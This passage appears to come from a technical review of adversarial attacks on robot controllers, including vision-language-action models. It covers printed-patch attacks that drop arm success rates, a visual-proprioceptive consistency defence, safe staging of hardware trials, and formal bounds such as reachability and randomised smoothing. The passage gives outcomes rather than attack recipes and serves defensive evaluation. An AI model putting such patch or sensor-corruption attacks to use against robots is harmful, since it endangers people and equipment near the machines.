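*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) tests a defence on a WidowX arm. The defence uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then checks whether the network's visual features place it there. If they don't, the defence masks the suspicious part of the image. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a printed-patch attack on a PiPER arm. The table adds Wilson intervals, which are not from the papers.

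| Arm | Trials per condition | Success without patch | Success with patch | 95% interval with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | 20 | 95% | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| WidowX with defence | 20 | – | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| ROKAE, first comparison | 50 | 72% | 12% | 6% to 24% |
| ROKAE, second comparison | 50 | 58% | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| PiPER | 100 | 72% | 23% | 16% to 32% |

The attacks are strong enough that even 20 trials show a large effect. But 20 trials give only a rough estimate of the defended arm's true failure rate under attack, which could be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

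There is less evidence about recovery on hardware. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed a printed patch to a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze, resumed when they removed the patch, and froze again when they put it back. This demonstration does not give a recovery rate. It is also an easy case, because a frozen arm hardly disturbs the scene. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the patch kept the arm moving, and most runs failed to recover after two seconds.

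### Staging the trials safely

Hardware trials should begin where a failure does no damage. The stages below apply ordinary engineering caution to the walking robot and are not a published standard.

1. Hang the robot with its feet off the ground, and inject the corruption in software. Check that the network's inputs, the delays and the commands match the simulation.
2. Lower it onto a soft floor in a slack harness, with speed and torque reduced. Begin with the smallest corruption and the shortest exposure.
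3. Increase either the size or the duration, never both at once, and only after the robot has passed at the current level.
4. Replace the software injection with the physical source, here a loudspeaker, and measure how much the gyroscope reading really changes.
5. Restore full speed and torque, with the harness still attached.

The emergency stop must not depend on the sensor under attack. An external tracking system can trigger it, with a person also ready to press a button. Cutting power makes a walking robot collapse, so the robot has to stay in its harness even when the stop works. Shi and colleagues stopped their 3° test early and then reduced the attack to 2°, but starting at 2° would have been safer.

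A tester comparing two controllers should alternate between them, because motors warm up and floors wear. Guidance summarised by Abuelsamen also recommends writing the success criteria beforehand, matching the starting positions by overlaying camera images, hiding which controller is running, and having the runs scored by someone who didn't write the criteria.

Twenty hardware runs are too few to confirm a simulated failure rate of 1%, but they can refute it. If the rate were 1%, three or more falls in 20 runs would happen about once in 1,000 such experiments, so a tester who saw three should stop trusting the simulator.

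Hardware runs can also correct a success rate estimated in simulation. In an invented example, the simulated robot succeeds in 95% of 1,000 runs. From 20 matched starts, it succeeds 19 times and the real robot 16 times. The real robot's success rate is 15 percentage points lower on these starts, so subtracting 15 points from the 1,000-run estimate gives 80%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops confidence intervals for estimates that combine simulated and hardware runs in this way. According to Abuelsamen, the method reduces the number of hardware trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, but gives no reduction when they are unrelated.

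### What formal bounds add

Testing can't rule out an attack that nobody tried. A formal bound can, for a mathematical model of the system.

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states. At each step, it calculates every command the network could give for any reading within the budget, then every state the plant could reach next. If none of the reachable states is a failure state, no attacker within the budget can cause that failure in the model during those steps. The same calculation can prove recovery if it continues with clean readings after the release and the whole set is within the tolerance before the deadline.

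The exact sets soon become too complicated, so the software encloses them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large. The excess can grow quickly. For the uncapped plant with a sensor error of up to 1, the true limits on |x| after one, two and three steps are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05. A crude method that bounds the command and the state separately ignores how the command opposes the drift, and gives 0.6, 1.62 and 3.35. These bounds are valid but useless, because they are too loose to rule out divergence in a safe plant. Better methods track how the command depends on the state, but they need more computation.

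This limits the method to small systems. The standard problems in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification software, have mostly had at most about a dozen state variables and networks of a few hundred neurons. That may be enough for a drone's attitude controller, but OpenVLA has seven billion weights, and an attacker using a colour patch of 50 × 50 pixels can choose 7,500 numbers.

Certified return scales better because it needs no model of the plant or the network. One version, randomised smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, in service as well as in testing. Let p be the probability that the controller succeeds with this noise and no attack, where success can mean finishing the task or earning at least a stated return. If the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a total size of at most B (the square root of the sum of their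 squares), the probability of success is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for every attack within the budget, including adaptive ones. The tester has to estimate p from runs, and 299 without a failure show with 95% confidence that it is at least 99%.

The bound is weak against lasting corruption because the total budget, B, grows with the corruption's duration. With σ = 0.1 radians per second, p = 99% and a constant gyroscope bias of 0.01 radians per second, B over two seconds (100 steps) is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, and the guaranteed success rate is 91%. Over the walking robot's 40-second run, B is 0.45 and the guarantee drops to 1.6%. The robot would probably tolerate a bias this small, but the bound is too weak to prove it, and the smallest bias in the specification is ten times larger. Adding more noise would strengthen the bound only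 if the robot could still walk with it.

As of 2026, there appears to be no useful formal bound on the closed-loop behaviour of a camera-driven controller as large as OpenVLA. It is more realistic to prove properties of a small backup controller that takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. The proof applies only if the backup starts from a state covered by the analysis, so the tester still has to measure how often the large controller hands over the robot in such a state.
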